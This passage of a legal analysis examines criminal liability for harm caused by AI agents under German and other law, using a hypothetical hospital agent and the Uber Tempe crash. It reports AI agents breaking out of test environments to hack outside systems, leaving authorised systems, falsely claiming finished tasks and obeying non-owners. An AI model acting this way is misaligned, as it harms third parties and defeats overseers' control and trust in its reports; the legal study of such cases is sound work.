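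Chinese lawyers face the same question. Under Article 15 of China's Criminal Law, the test is whether the defendant should have foreseen that the act might have consequences harmful to society, but the article does not specify how definite those consequences must be. A vague standard would be hard on developers, who already struggle to work out what care they owe, as Kızılırmak notes, citing Shuhong Zhao's 2024 book on criminal imputation.

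The apprehension theory would not make every developer guilty, because it also requires that the defendant failed to take a reasonable measure. Its weakness is that unease often does not show which measure to take. In the Morinaga case it did, because the worry was about what was in the powder, which a laboratory could have tested. No single test can settle a developer's worry that an agent may do something bad. The theory would make the most difference when an agent fails in a way nobody has seen before, which is also when it is hardest to say what the developer did wrong. In the hospital case the theory makes no difference, because the developer has counted the departures.

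### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that AI systems had broken into other people's computers. For most of the history of this debate, that had been a hypothetical example.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August. It had also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the week from 7 to 13 July, when many of the key events took place. Their analysis runs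 to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were taking part in security tests and, as Anthropic explained in September, had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact, a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

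On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed the same day that two outside testing partners had also found its models acting beyond a test's intended limits. Axios reported that Meta had made a similar admission about its own models.

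Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that the law would be clear if a person had done this, but that nobody can yet say who is liable for an autonomous agent. German criminal law is less uncertain, because it punishes unauthorised access to computers and data, which is what the companies disclosed, only if someone acted with intent. Nothing in the disclosures suggests that anyone at these companies wanted the break-ins. The incidents matter more for future cases, because they affect what developers can now be expected to foresee.

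### Who now has to expect a break-in

OpenAI had the earliest notice because, according to Axios, it saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Other leading developers had notice from 21 July at the latest. Anthropic's response shows that a careful competitor could review more than 141,000 test runs within nine days of the news, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. Anthropic also encouraged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews. A large developer that releases an agent today without having looked for such behaviour can hardly claim that the behaviour was unrecognisable.

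Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, far below the rate of 3 in 1,000 in the hospital case. But the figure is a poor guide to the risk after release, because most agents in such tests are not supposed to have internet access, while agents in ordinary use often need it.

Developers can also argue that the tests were too unusual to be a warning about ordinary products. OpenAI points out that some security tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards, and the models do not ordinarily behave this way in public use. The Claude models had been told that nothing around them was real. Hacking by a model is also less surprising in a test of hacking skills.

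These are fair points, but other evidence weakens them. OpenAI's agents also cheated in tests unrelated to security. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, compared this to a pupil who cheats in every class instead of just one. The UK institute's test was also closer to ordinary use in one respect, because the testers meant the model to have internet access.

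The incidents make it foreseeable that a capable agent with internet access may enter outside systems while pursuing its task. They do not show how often this happens when all safeguards are on. A developer needs its own tests to measure that, and the developer in the hospital case has them.

The same news creates different duties for different parties. A careful person at a leading laboratory would read the technical reports. A small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model should know of widely reported incidents, but it may have no access to the model's internal test results. The software firm in the hospital case, which only wanted a tidy database, could know in general terms that agents sometimes break out. It could not know that this one did so in 3 of every 1,000 tasks unless the developer disclosed it.

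Differences in what people within a company could foresee also matter, because German law punishes individuals. An engineer who saw the departure figures could foresee more than a colleague who designed the user interface. A manager who never asked for the figures may still be at fault if asking was part of the job.

### The system's own warnings as proof

In the United States, some scholars want to use an AI system's own output as evidence of what its developer could foresee. Andrew Selbst and Karni Chagal-Feferkorn propose that foreseeability include what the algorithm itself could predict. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) makes this idea part of a wider scheme, which would treat the goals a system pursues as evidence of its developers' intent, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took.

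A drug company cannot call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the same should apply to a developer whose system logged warnings or gave an action a high risk score. American courts already use manufacturers' internal documents in this way. In a 1981 case about the Ford Pinto, a California court relied on Ford's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company knew the fuel system was dangerous.

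Mukherjee and Chang also want to count the knowledge in a system's training data toward what its developer could have foreseen, although they leave the limits to the courts. This part of the proposal goes too far. A large language model learns from much of the public internet, which describes almost every known danger, including attacks on hospitals. If developers were treated as knowing all of it, almost every harm would be foreseeable, and the law would return to the result that Gless and Wohlers rejected.

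Logs and risk scores are better evidence, but a court must consider when the system produced them. Warnings from tests before release show what the developer could have known in time. A warning from the task that injured the patient came months later and could show only that somebody watching the agent live might have stopped it.

The number of warnings also matters. If the monitoring software flagged 1 in every 100 tasks, the developer in the hospital case would receive 10,000 warnings a year, and at most three of them would concern a task that ended in harm. The one relevant warning would look damning after the accident, even though nobody could have told it apart from the others beforehand.

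A German prosecutor would also have to show what a particular person knew or should have known. American courts can instead add up what different employees knew and attribute the total to the company, a doctrine that Mukherjee and Chang rely on. In Germany, a log that nobody read is evidence against an engineer only if it was the engineer's job to read it.

### Knowing the failure rate and releasing anyway

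A developer who has measured the failure rate cannot deny having foreseen the danger. The dispute is then whether the developer's conduct is still negligence. Negligence is conscious when people recognise a danger but trust that it will not lead to harm, and unconscious when they fail to notice a danger they should have noticed. Some writers doubt that the state may punish unconscious negligence, because doing so blames people for something that never entered their minds. German law punishes both forms under the same provisions.

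The more important distinction is between conscious negligence and conditional intent. According to the Federal Court of Justice, a person acts with conditional intent if they recognise that the result is possible and not entirely remote, and approve of it or at least resign themselves to it to reach their goal, even if they do not welcome it. A person who seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent, but a vague hope does not rule out intent.

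In 2016 two men raced through central Berlin at up to about 170 km/h, ran red lights and killed the driver of another car. A Berlin court convicted both of murder. The Federal Court overturned the verdict in 2018, partly because the trial court had found that the drivers formed intent only once they could no longer avoid the crash. After a retrial, the Federal Court upheld the murder conviction of the man whose car had hit the victim's. A prosecutor must therefore prove that a developer had intent while the developer could still have acted, usually at release or when later deciding to keep the agent in service.

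Intent is rare in cases about dangerous products, but Gless and Wohlers mention two situations where it can arise. A company may sell a product it already knows is dangerously defective. More often, it may discover a defect after the sale and save money by neither warning customers nor recalling the product.

The main example is a German case about a leather spray that had made users ill. The company's managers held a special meeting about the reports and decided to keep selling the spray unless further tests revealed a real defect. The courts convicted them of negligent bodily harm for injuries from cans made and delivered before the meeting, and of intentional bodily harm, on the basis of conditional intent, for injuries from cans made and delivered afterwards. The courts found intent even though the managers did not know which customers would fall ill, so intent does not require a known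 victim.

This case is uncomfortable for AI developers because a failure rate also predicts injuries to unknown people. The more of the predicted harms are injuries, the more uncomfortable it is. The developer in the hospital case expects three harms a year, but most may be purely financial. If one harm in ten is an injury, the chance of at least one injury in a year is about 26 per cent, and the developer can still seriously trust that nobody will get hurt. If every harm is an injury, the chance rises to about 95 per cent, and such trust is little more than a vague hope.

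The figures for unauthorised access are worse for the developer. With 3,000 departures a year, nobody can seriously trust that there will be none. A court could still acquit the developer of an intentional computer crime if it shared Susanne Beck's doubt that knowing in general that departures will happen is enough for intent. That doubt is convincing for a developer who has met the duty of care, but less so for one who has left out a safeguard it required.

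On the facts given, the developer in the hospital case is probably guilty at most of conscious negligence. It knew a rate of departures, but nothing suggests that it had heard of injured patients. If hospitals had reported injuries, and the managers had met to discuss the reports and decided to keep selling the agent without the safeguard, their position would resemble that of the leather-spray managers after the special meeting. The maximum sentence would rise from three years to five, and the prosecution could argue that the managers had also accepted the break-ins and so committed the computer offences, which do not cover negligence.

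## When developers, deployers and users may rely on each other

In the hospital case, the developer and the software firm may each have relied on the other to keep the agent within bounds. German criminal law applies the trust principle (*Vertrauensgrundsatz*) to such reliance. Under this principle, a careful person may assume that others will do their part unless there is reason to doubt it. Kızılırmak reports a widely held view that this is a form of permitted risk. Other people's carelessness is a danger, but the law lets people disregard it within limits.

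### From road junctions to operating theatres

The principle comes from road traffic. Bautista Pizarro's monograph on the subject traces a change there from distrust to trust. A driver with the right of way must slow down reasonably at a junction, but need not stop to check that everyone else is obeying the signs. If another driver fails to give way and the cars collide, the other driver is responsible. Traffic would barely move if drivers had to allow for every mistake others might make.

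Courts later extended the principle to other kinds of divided work. In a 1979 case about surgery, the Federal Court of Justice held that an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate their work properly. Specialists could not concentrate on their own tasks if they had to check everyone else's, and they often lack the knowledge to check them. The rule is stricter for superiors. Chief physicians may rely on junior staff only if they choose suitable people and instruct and supervise them. The same applies in firms, where an employee can be at fault for a mistake and a superior for failing to catch it.

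The principle does not protect people who have broken their own duty of care, because someone who carelessly creates a danger may not count on others to make up for it. Reliance also ends when there are concrete signs that another person is not doing their part, for instance because they are drunk or inexperienced. A waiter who serves a poisoned meal is not responsible for the guest's death, even if he hated the guest, unless he had reason to suspect the cook. Supervisors have less room for trust than colleagues of equal rank, because their job is to catch other people's mistakes.

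### When everyone relies on someone else

Harm from an AI agent usually involves many people, which makes it hard to establish whose contribution caused the harm and who was careless. German law does not recognise complicity in negligence, so a prosecutor has to prove each defendant's own breach. The trust principle helps define what each person had to do. In Kızılırmak's example, a company that builds self-driving cars may assume that the chips it buys are free of defects once it has tested them reasonably. It does not have to examine every chip as a chip maker would, but it would breach its duty if it sold the cars without any inspection.

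If several people were careless, each can be guilty. Suppose one company offers a language model, another customises it, and both breach their duties. Neither can avoid liability by arguing that the harm would not have happened if the other had taken care.

The difficult case arises when everyone's reliance looks reasonable. The developer leaves permissions to the software firm, the firm leaves safety to the developer, and the employee entering the task trusts both. If none of them breached a duty, nobody is guilty, even though a simple restriction would have protected the patient. The trust principle cannot resolve this by itself, because it lets people rely on others to perform their duties but does not determine what those duties are.

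It would be sensible to let people leave a precaution to someone else only if they have reason to think that the other person knows to take it. A developer whose manual does not mention permissions has no such reason. This limit would not settle every case, but it would stop each side from relying on the other when they had never agreed who would take the precaution.

Open-source software, which many independent contributors write and anyone may reuse, often has no agreed division of tasks. Kızılırmak would therefore allow less reliance there, and suggests that whoever uses the final system may have to review all of it thoroughly. Such a review is reasonable to expect from a company that turns open-source code into a product, but not from a small business that only uses the product.

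### Between developer and deployer

A manufacturer may generally assume that customers will use its product correctly if it has clearly warned them of the risks. But it must allow for common mistakes. Kızılırmak discusses a car that asks its driver to take over in an emergency. The manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will not react, so it should design the car to stop safely when that happens. This duty does not excuse a driver who fails to react.

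A developer should expect some customers to give an agent more access than it needs, since that is often the quickest way to get it working. The developer can reduce the danger by supplying the agent with narrow permissions and requiring customers to widen them deliberately. A customer who widens them without good reason would bear more of the responsibility. A developer that supplies the agent with every permission switched on has much less reason to rely on customers to switch off those they don't need.

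Kızılırmak would let the makers of self-driving cars rely on other people less than human drivers do. People need the trust principle because they cannot watch everything at once, whereas a car with many sensors can watch a pedestrian at a red light and the rest of the road at the same time. The car should slow down if the pedestrian seems about to step out, even though it has the right of way. This suggests that developers of agents should not rely on other organisations to secure every server. An agent can check whether its task permits it to enter a system, and a weak password at the hospital does not give it permission.

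The deployer may usually rely on the developer's safety claims, because it cannot examine the model or repeat the developer's tests. According to Kızılırmak, people may no longer rely on a machine once the manufacturer's warnings, media reports or odd behaviour suggest a problem. After the widely reported break-ins of 2026, a deployer can no longer assume that agents always stay within the systems they are authorised to use. It should at least take ordinary precautions, such as not giving an agent passwords that its task doesn't require.

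American civil law imposes similar duties. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that a business could be liable for selecting an agent without reasonable care or for failing to supervise it. A German criminal court would instead ask what the individual who chose or configured the agent should have done.

### Whether a machine can be trusted

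Lawyers disagree about whether the trust principle can apply to machines. Supporters point out that a well-tested machine can be more dependable than a person, who may be tired or upset. People already rely on machines this way. Drivers may check their tyres before a journey, but they do not inspect the engine and brakes every day.

Opponents reply that AI systems are too unpredictable and do not act for reasons, so the law should treat them as sources of danger. They also ask where the principle would stop, since it could also cover a barrier that opens when someone scans a card. Kızılırmak finds the principle difficult to apply to machines at present, because people still have a duty to check that these systems work properly.

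Courts have been strict with people who relied on machines. In 2007 a Munich court made a driver pay for damage after a parking sensor failed to give a warning, because drivers have to look for themselves. In Switzerland in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot drove into vehicles at a roadworks site while its driver was distracted by his phone. The driver blamed the autopilot, but the court found him grossly negligent because he had not looked at the road for at least 20 seconds. Both cases involved equipment meant only to assist a driver, so they do not settle how far people may rely on a system designed to work without constant attention.

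A machine cannot be trusted in the same sense as a person. A driver may trust a stranger at a junction because the stranger has a legal duty to obey the signs. A machine has no duties, so a user can rely only on its tested performance and on the people who tested it. That reliance is justified only for the kinds of task and conditions that the tests covered.

A user's own experience may be poor evidence of how safe an agent is. If the agent in the hospital case leaves its authorised systems in 3 of every 1,000 tasks, a user who gives it 100 tasks has a 74 per cent chance of encountering no departures. If one does occur, the user may not notice it, because most departures do no damage. Users therefore depend on the developer to run much larger tests and report the results honestly. They still have to act on obvious signs of trouble, such as a request for the password to an unfamiliar server.

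### When one agent relies on another

When a deployer lets one agent divide a task among several others, the legal question is whether the people behind one agent may rely on another agent to work properly. Kızılırmak thinks a version of the trust principle could apply to self-driving cars that communicate over a shared network. Cars outside the network would still have to allow for other vehicles' foreseeable mistakes.

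An agent's report that it has finished a task is not enough evidence that the work was done, so a careful deployer should check the result whenever a mistake could hurt someone. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. In several cases, the agents reported that they had completed a task when they had not. Some obeyed people other than their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the study does not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

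Small risks also add up when a task passes through several agents. If ten agents each have a 3-in-1,000 chance of leaving their authorised systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 3 per cent, assuming the departures are independent. A deployer who knows only the failure rate for a single agent may therefore underestimate the overall risk. According to Gabison and Xian, when an agent chooses other agents for parts of a task, American law is more likely to treat a bad choice as a failure of supervision than of selection. This seems sensible, because the deployer let the first agent choose the others instead of choosing them itself.

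### The safety operator in Tempe

Developers and deployers often try to control the danger by having a person supervise the system. Uber had a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

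| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | The car's system first detected Herzberg, but did not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have seen her |
| 1.2 | The system calculated that a crash was imminent, but held back emergency braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer away |

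The NTSB found that Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television show and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and that she was looking at a work messaging program, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

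The NTSB also criticised Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's equipment. Uber's software delayed hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not brake hard if doing so could only make a crash less severe. The display did not alert the operator before the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

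Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, initially with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) decided whether to charge Uber because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before. The Yavapai office found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

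Under German law, the trust principle would have given Uber's managers little protection, because they had a duty to supervise the operators and had cameras for doing so. A conviction for negligent killing would still have been uncertain, because the prosecution would have needed to show that proper care would almost certainly have saved Herzberg. Volvo's simulations suggested only that the standard braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Roxin's risk-increase theory would have made a conviction easier.

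### Scapegoats and real supervisors

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can be blamed for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Kızılırmak sees a similar danger that anyone who has to supervise an autonomous system could take the blame for its failures, allowing the manufacturer to escape responsibility.

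The criticism is partly right about Tempe. On the NTSB's figures, Vasquez could have reacted if she had been watching, so she was not blamed for something beyond her control, though the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The stronger complaint is that nobody at Uber was prosecuted over a system that depended so heavily on one person's attention.

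An operator's lapse in attention was also foreseeable. The NTSB describes "automation complacency", in which people monitor a machine less carefully the more reliably it works, and so become more likely to miss a failure. A person watching the agent in the hospital case would see a departure in only about 1 of every 333 tasks, and would probably find it hard to stay alert in between. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, reject a general requirement of permanent human oversight because, in their view, it conflicts with what is known about human attention and often removes the benefit of automation.

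Supervision can still work if the person gets a clear warning and enough time to act. Kızılırmak would require the driver of a self-driving car to respond to its warnings and to intervene if they notice a danger. If a warning comes too late, the driver is not to blame, because the law cannot demand the impossible. Giannini and Kwik add that developers should test whether people can take over in the time they have. A developer of AI agents could do this by staging departures from an agent's intended behavior and counting how many the supervisors stop.

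### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, takes a similar approach to driverless vehicles in regular service. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve certain manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must be able to drive itself within its approved area and must bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the limits of its abilities.

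If the vehicle needs the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving function, it must signal this in good time. The supervisor must then assess the proposed manoeuvre or switch off the function without delay, and breaches that duty by ignoring the signal. If the supervisor never received a signal, they have a much better defence, and the next question is whether the manufacturer or the vehicle's keeper breached their own duties.

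These rules would not have covered Uber's car, because the Act deals with test vehicles separately and requires somebody to supervise them constantly. But the rules avoid the main weakness of Uber's arrangement, which relied on a person to notice a rare failure without any alert. The Act is less clear about cars that still have a driver. It lets the driver look away from the road while the system is driving but requires them to remain ready to take over. Critics say this leaves the driver's duties uncertain.

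Unlike a car travelling at 45 miles an hour, a software agent can usually wait for a supervisor's decision. For example, it can stop before connecting to an unfamiliar server until somebody approves the connection. A supervisor who only watches a list of the agent's actions may see a deletion after it has happened. Approval gives the supervisor real control as long as requests are rare enough to read properly. If the agent sends hundreds of requests a day and nearly all are harmless, the supervisor will probably start approving them without looking. A developer that designed the system this way should not be able to put all the blame on the supervisor.

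### The hospital case with and without a warning

Suppose the developer had told the software firm how often the agent leaves its authorised systems and advised the firm to block every connection except the one to its database. A manager at the firm read the warning but left the other connections open to save time. After this warning, the manager was not entitled to rely on the agent to stay in the database. If blocking the connections would almost certainly have kept the agent out of the hospital's server, the patient's injury is imputable to the manager.

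The developer would argue that it was entitled to rely on a customer it had warned. This argument is strong if the developer took every other precaution the law required. But a court would probably find that the duty of care required the further safeguard, and this would weaken the argument because the trust principle does not protect people who broke their own duty. The argument is weaker still if the developer knew that many customers ignore such advice. A court might find the manager so grossly careless that the developer is no longer responsible, but not if the safeguard was partly meant to protect against careless customers. Even then, the developer's staff might be acquitted under the courts' test, because there was only a two-in-three chance that the safeguard would have prevented this injury.

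Now suppose the developer kept its figures to itself and the software firm received no warning. The firm could then rely more on the developer, although news reports gave it reason to take ordinary precautions. A manager who gave the agent only the access that seemed necessary for the task was probably not negligent, but one who gave it an administrator's passwords for no good reason might have been.

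The developer could not rely on the firm to guard against a danger that the developer had concealed. The failure to warn might be easier to prosecute than the missing safeguard. Under Puppe's rule, a court must assume that the firm would have done whatever a warning obliged it to do. If a warning would have obliged the firm to block the connections, and blocking them would almost certainly have prevented the injury, the one-in-three doubt about the safeguard would not matter. The prosecution would still have to identify the person at the developer whose job it was to warn customers.

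## Manufacturers' duties in criminal law and proposals for new offences

A prosecutor who blames a company's product for an injury must identify the people in the company who should have prevented it. German courts have done this in cases about ordinary products, under what lawyers call criminal product liability. This area of law has few statutes of its own, so the courts apply the general offences of killing and bodily injury to managers and engineers. They ask first what the company had to do and then whose job it was to do it.

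### The leather-spray case

The leading decision is the Federal Court of Justice's leather-spray judgment of July 1990. In late 1980, a company that made sprays for shoes and other leather goods began receiving reports that users were falling ill. They coughed, struggled to breathe and ran fevers, and some needed intensive care for fluid in the lungs. The company changed the formula, but the reports continued. At a special meeting in May 1981, the managing directors decided to keep selling the sprays and to print better warnings on the cans. The company recalled the sprays in 1983, after the health authorities intervened.

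Nobody could establish which ingredient in the sprays made people ill, or how, but the Federal Court accepted that the sprays had caused the injuries. It held that a trial court may find causation without identifying the harmful substance if it can rule out the other possible explanations. Critics object that nobody can rule out every other cause without understanding how the suspected one works. That standard is too strict, since researchers showed that smoking causes lung cancer long before they understood the mechanism. But the critics are right that a criminal court needs more than a suspicious pattern of complaints.

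An AI agent raises a similar problem, because nobody may be able to explain why it chose to enter a hospital's server. The logs can still show that it did so and deleted the schedule. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (Ibold 2024), proving that an AI product can cause a given kind of harm is usually unproblematic. The leather-spray rule therefore helps with the easier part of the case. It does not help to prove with near certainty, as the courts require, that a missing precaution would have prevented the injury.

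Many of the cans had left the factory before the directors knew enough to act. For those cans, the directors were at fault for doing nothing afterwards, and German law punishes an omission only if the person had a special duty to prevent the harm. The court held that the directors had this duty because the company had put a dangerous product on the market, even if nobody had been careless at that time. It also reasoned that a manufacturer's recall is likely to work better than anyone else's warning, because complaints end up with the manufacturer, and dealers and customers expect it to understand the product.

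The court held that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall. A director who had not tried could not defend himself by arguing that his colleagues would probably have outvoted him. If that were a defence, every member of a unanimous board could use it and nobody would be guilty. It was also no defence that product safety was another director's department, because a crisis of this kind concerns the whole board.

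The same reasoning would apply to a committee that decides whether to release an AI agent. Members would have a good defence if they had argued and voted for a further safeguard and lost, but not if they had stayed silent because the decision seemed settled.

### From spray cans to agents

German law distinguishes several duties of manufacturers, which carry over to agents fairly well:

| Duty | For a leather spray | For an AI agent |
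|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose ingredients that do not make users ill | Confine the agent to its authorised systems, protect it against hijacking and test each version |
| Instruction | Print directions and warnings on the can | Tell deployers how often the agent leaves its authorised systems and how to limit its access |
| Monitoring | Collect and investigate complaints | Analyse logs and incident reports, and follow news of similar products |
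| Recall | Stop sales and call back cans already sold | Suspend the agent or a dangerous function, or replace it with a safer version |

Manufacturers must also avoid production faults in individual items. This matters less for software, because every copy of a version is normally the same.

Ibold argues that the maker of an AI product keeps more control over it after release than the maker of an ordinary product does. AI systems usually record what they do, so the maker keeps learning about their risks. The maker can also correct errors through updates and show warnings in the product itself. Ibold therefore calls the maker the "cheapest cost avoider", an economic term for the party that can prevent the harm with the least effort. Sachoulidou also considers a duty to monitor products after sale, particularly those that receive updates and patches.

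Ibold bases this duty on the fact that the company created a risk, still controls it and knows more about it than the people exposed to it. This is a better basis than wrongful creation of the danger, which would leave a developer whose release was lawful with no duty to act when the agent later proved more dangerous than expected. It also fits the rule that a developer can lose permission to take a risk as knowledge advances.

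Duties before and after release also affect each other. *Bestrafte Innovation?* (Münster, 2022), a monograph on criminal liability for releasing autonomous machines, discusses whether the duty of care would be more definite if it were considered together with recall duties, on an American model. This would make sense for agents, because a developer that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it within minutes, whereas one that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot get the copies back. The second developer should need stronger evidence of safety before release.

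In the hospital case, the agent leaves its authorised systems about eight times a day, but a departure causes harm only about once every four months. A developer that monitored the agent's logs would see the problem within days and have time to act. It would not always have to switch the agent off, and a sudden shutdown can itself do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a customer's database. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers until a person approves them might be enough.

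The measure required of the developer also affects what a prosecutor can prove. If the developer only had to add the further safeguard, the one-in-three doubt about its effect remains. That doubt disappears if the developer had to suspend the agent, because a suspended agent cannot enter a server.

Suppose hospitals had reported several injuries, and the developer needed two weeks to install the safeguard. If it had to suspend the agent during those weeks and failed to do so, the managers responsible could be criminally liable for an injury that happened in that time, even under the courts' strict test. If the injury happened a month later, they could argue that the agent would by then have been lawfully back in service with the safeguard, and the one-in-three doubt would apply again. A longer failure could therefore be harder to punish. This odd result is one reason some lawyers want an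 offence that does not depend on what would have happened if the developer had acted lawfully.

### Individuals and companies

In the leather-spray case, the courts could blame directors who had met and made a decision. Many people contribute to an AI agent, and this "problem of many hands" may mean that none of them saw the whole danger.

Germany cannot avoid this difficulty by convicting the company. Weigend explains in *Forms of Robot Liability* that the authorities can impose a regulatory fine on a company if its leading managers committed an offence or culpably failed to prevent one by employees. A 2020 draft law would have introduced corporate sanctions closer to criminal punishment, but it failed in 2021 because the governing coalition could not agree on it. The present fine depends on wrongdoing by individuals. If no one in the hospital case committed negligent bodily harm, because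 the missing safeguard might not have prevented the injury, the authorities cannot fine the company for that offence either.

Other countries go further. Since a 1909 Supreme Court decision, American federal law has allowed companies to be held criminally liable for their employees' crimes. In Austria, a company is liable for a manager's offence if it was committed on the company's behalf or breached the company's duties. It is also liable for an employee's unlawful act if careful management could have prevented the act or made it much harder. Swiss law can attribute an offence to a company whose poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual responsible.

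Critics of corporate punishment argue that a company has no conscience and cannot feel guilt, and that a fine hurts shareholders, creditors and employees who did nothing wrong. Weigend concedes that corporate criminal liability is based more on practical needs than on consistent theory, and regards it as a policy choice. Such liability also does not guarantee that a company will be charged. Prosecutors in Arizona could consider charges against Uber after the fatal crash in Tempe but brought none.

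For countries that do punish companies, Weigend proposes a special rule for harm caused by AI systems when nobody can trace the failure to a particular person. The company must have controlled the system and benefited from it, and people in the company must have been at least negligent in designing, testing or supervising it. The prosecution must also show that the company could have avoided the harm with proper care. Without such a rule, companies might escape criminal liability by replacing employees with machines. Weigend rejects liability without fault because it would discourage useful technology.

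This proposal would help when someone at the developer was clearly careless but nobody can say who. But it would not remove the doubt about whether the further safeguard would have protected the patient. A statute would also have to specify which company is responsible, because the firms that design, sell and use a system may all have some control over it.

Under European Union rules on data protection and large online platforms, authorities can fine a company for a breach without identifying the individual who committed it. Ibold observes that the AI Act does not adopt this approach for fines that member states impose, so Germany's narrower rule about leading managers applies. She considers the broader approach more effective. According to Kızılırmak, Ibold would keep such fines separate from criminal punishment, which requires personal guilt. The difference matters less for general-purpose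 AI models, because the European Commission itself can fine the provider.

### Punishing the release itself

An endangerment offence, such as drunk driving, requires no injury. If parliament made it a crime to release an AI agent without adequate safeguards, a prosecutor would not have to show how those safeguards might have changed the outcome of a particular accident.

In 1971 a group of law professors published an alternative draft of the German Criminal Code that would have punished the sale of mass-produced medicines without approval from a testing agency. The offence would have applied even if the medicine was safe and no patient was injured. Supporters cited the Contergan trial, which had ended without a verdict in 1970, as evidence that offences based on injury can fail against mass-produced products. Contergan was a sleeping pill that had caused severe malformations in thousands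 of children.

More recent proposals differ in what they forbid and in whether someone must come to harm:

| Proposal | Forbidden conduct | Is harm required? |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 draft | Selling a mass-produced medicine without approval | No |
| Freund | Putting or leaving on the market an object that is capable of injuring people, or strongly suspected of it | No |
| Hilgendorf | Putting a dangerous product on the market without adequate safeguards | Yes: bodily injury or significant property damage |
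| Lohmann | Putting an AI system on the market that goes on learning in use | Yes: harm to life, body, property or honour |

Freund's draft covers all products and sets a maximum sentence of five years, or three for negligence. Lohmann formulates her own version but advises against it, because she thinks civil law and existing injury offences could protect people with less interference. Kızılırmak examines Hilgendorf's proposal in detail and finds it practical, with reservations, but does not draft a separate offence. Weigend's rule on companies applies only after harm and requires proof that care would have avoided it, so it is not an endangerment offence.

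Hilgendorf's proposal is therefore narrower than the label suggests. Harm must occur, but the defendant need not have intended or foreseen it. German lawyers call such a requirement an objective condition of punishability. The prosecution must prove that the defendant released the product without adequate safeguards and that the product caused the harm, but not that adequate safeguards would have prevented it.

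This would produce much the same result as Roxin's risk-increase theory. But critics could no longer object that judges were overriding the legislature, because the legislature would have made the choice.

#### Is the offence too vague?

The word "adequate" would leave developers as uncertain as they are now. Kızılırmak asks what adequate safety measures are and who would decide. One suggestion is an approval body modelled on Germany's technical inspection associations (TÜV), with state authority and democratic oversight. A developer that released its agent without approval would then know that it was committing a crime.

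Kızılırmak's worry about checklists also applies to such approval. Companies might do less research of their own because they expect inspectors to find any problems. The 1971 draft would have limited this danger, since approval of a medicine did not excuse its maker's other carelessness.

Approval also suits medicines better than agents, because a medicine stays the same for years and an agent may change every few weeks. An offence could instead punish developers who breach a few specific duties, such as testing whether each version can break out of its containment and reporting the results truthfully. The offence would not cover some dangerous releases, but engineers could tell in advance what it required.

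#### Would it punish too much?

The most far-reaching idea is to punish harm even when no one is at fault. Ibold expects this to influence companies' behaviour but rejects it on the ground that the state may not punish conduct it permits, an argument much like Fateh-Moghadam's.

An endangerment offence that requires fault avoids this objection, and Ibold thinks that parliament could lawfully create one. But the offence could not punish a release that the AI Act allows. Courts would have to interpret it in line with the Act and product safety law, so they would assess care in nearly the same way as they do now. The offence would make proof easier, but it would not clarify what care is required.

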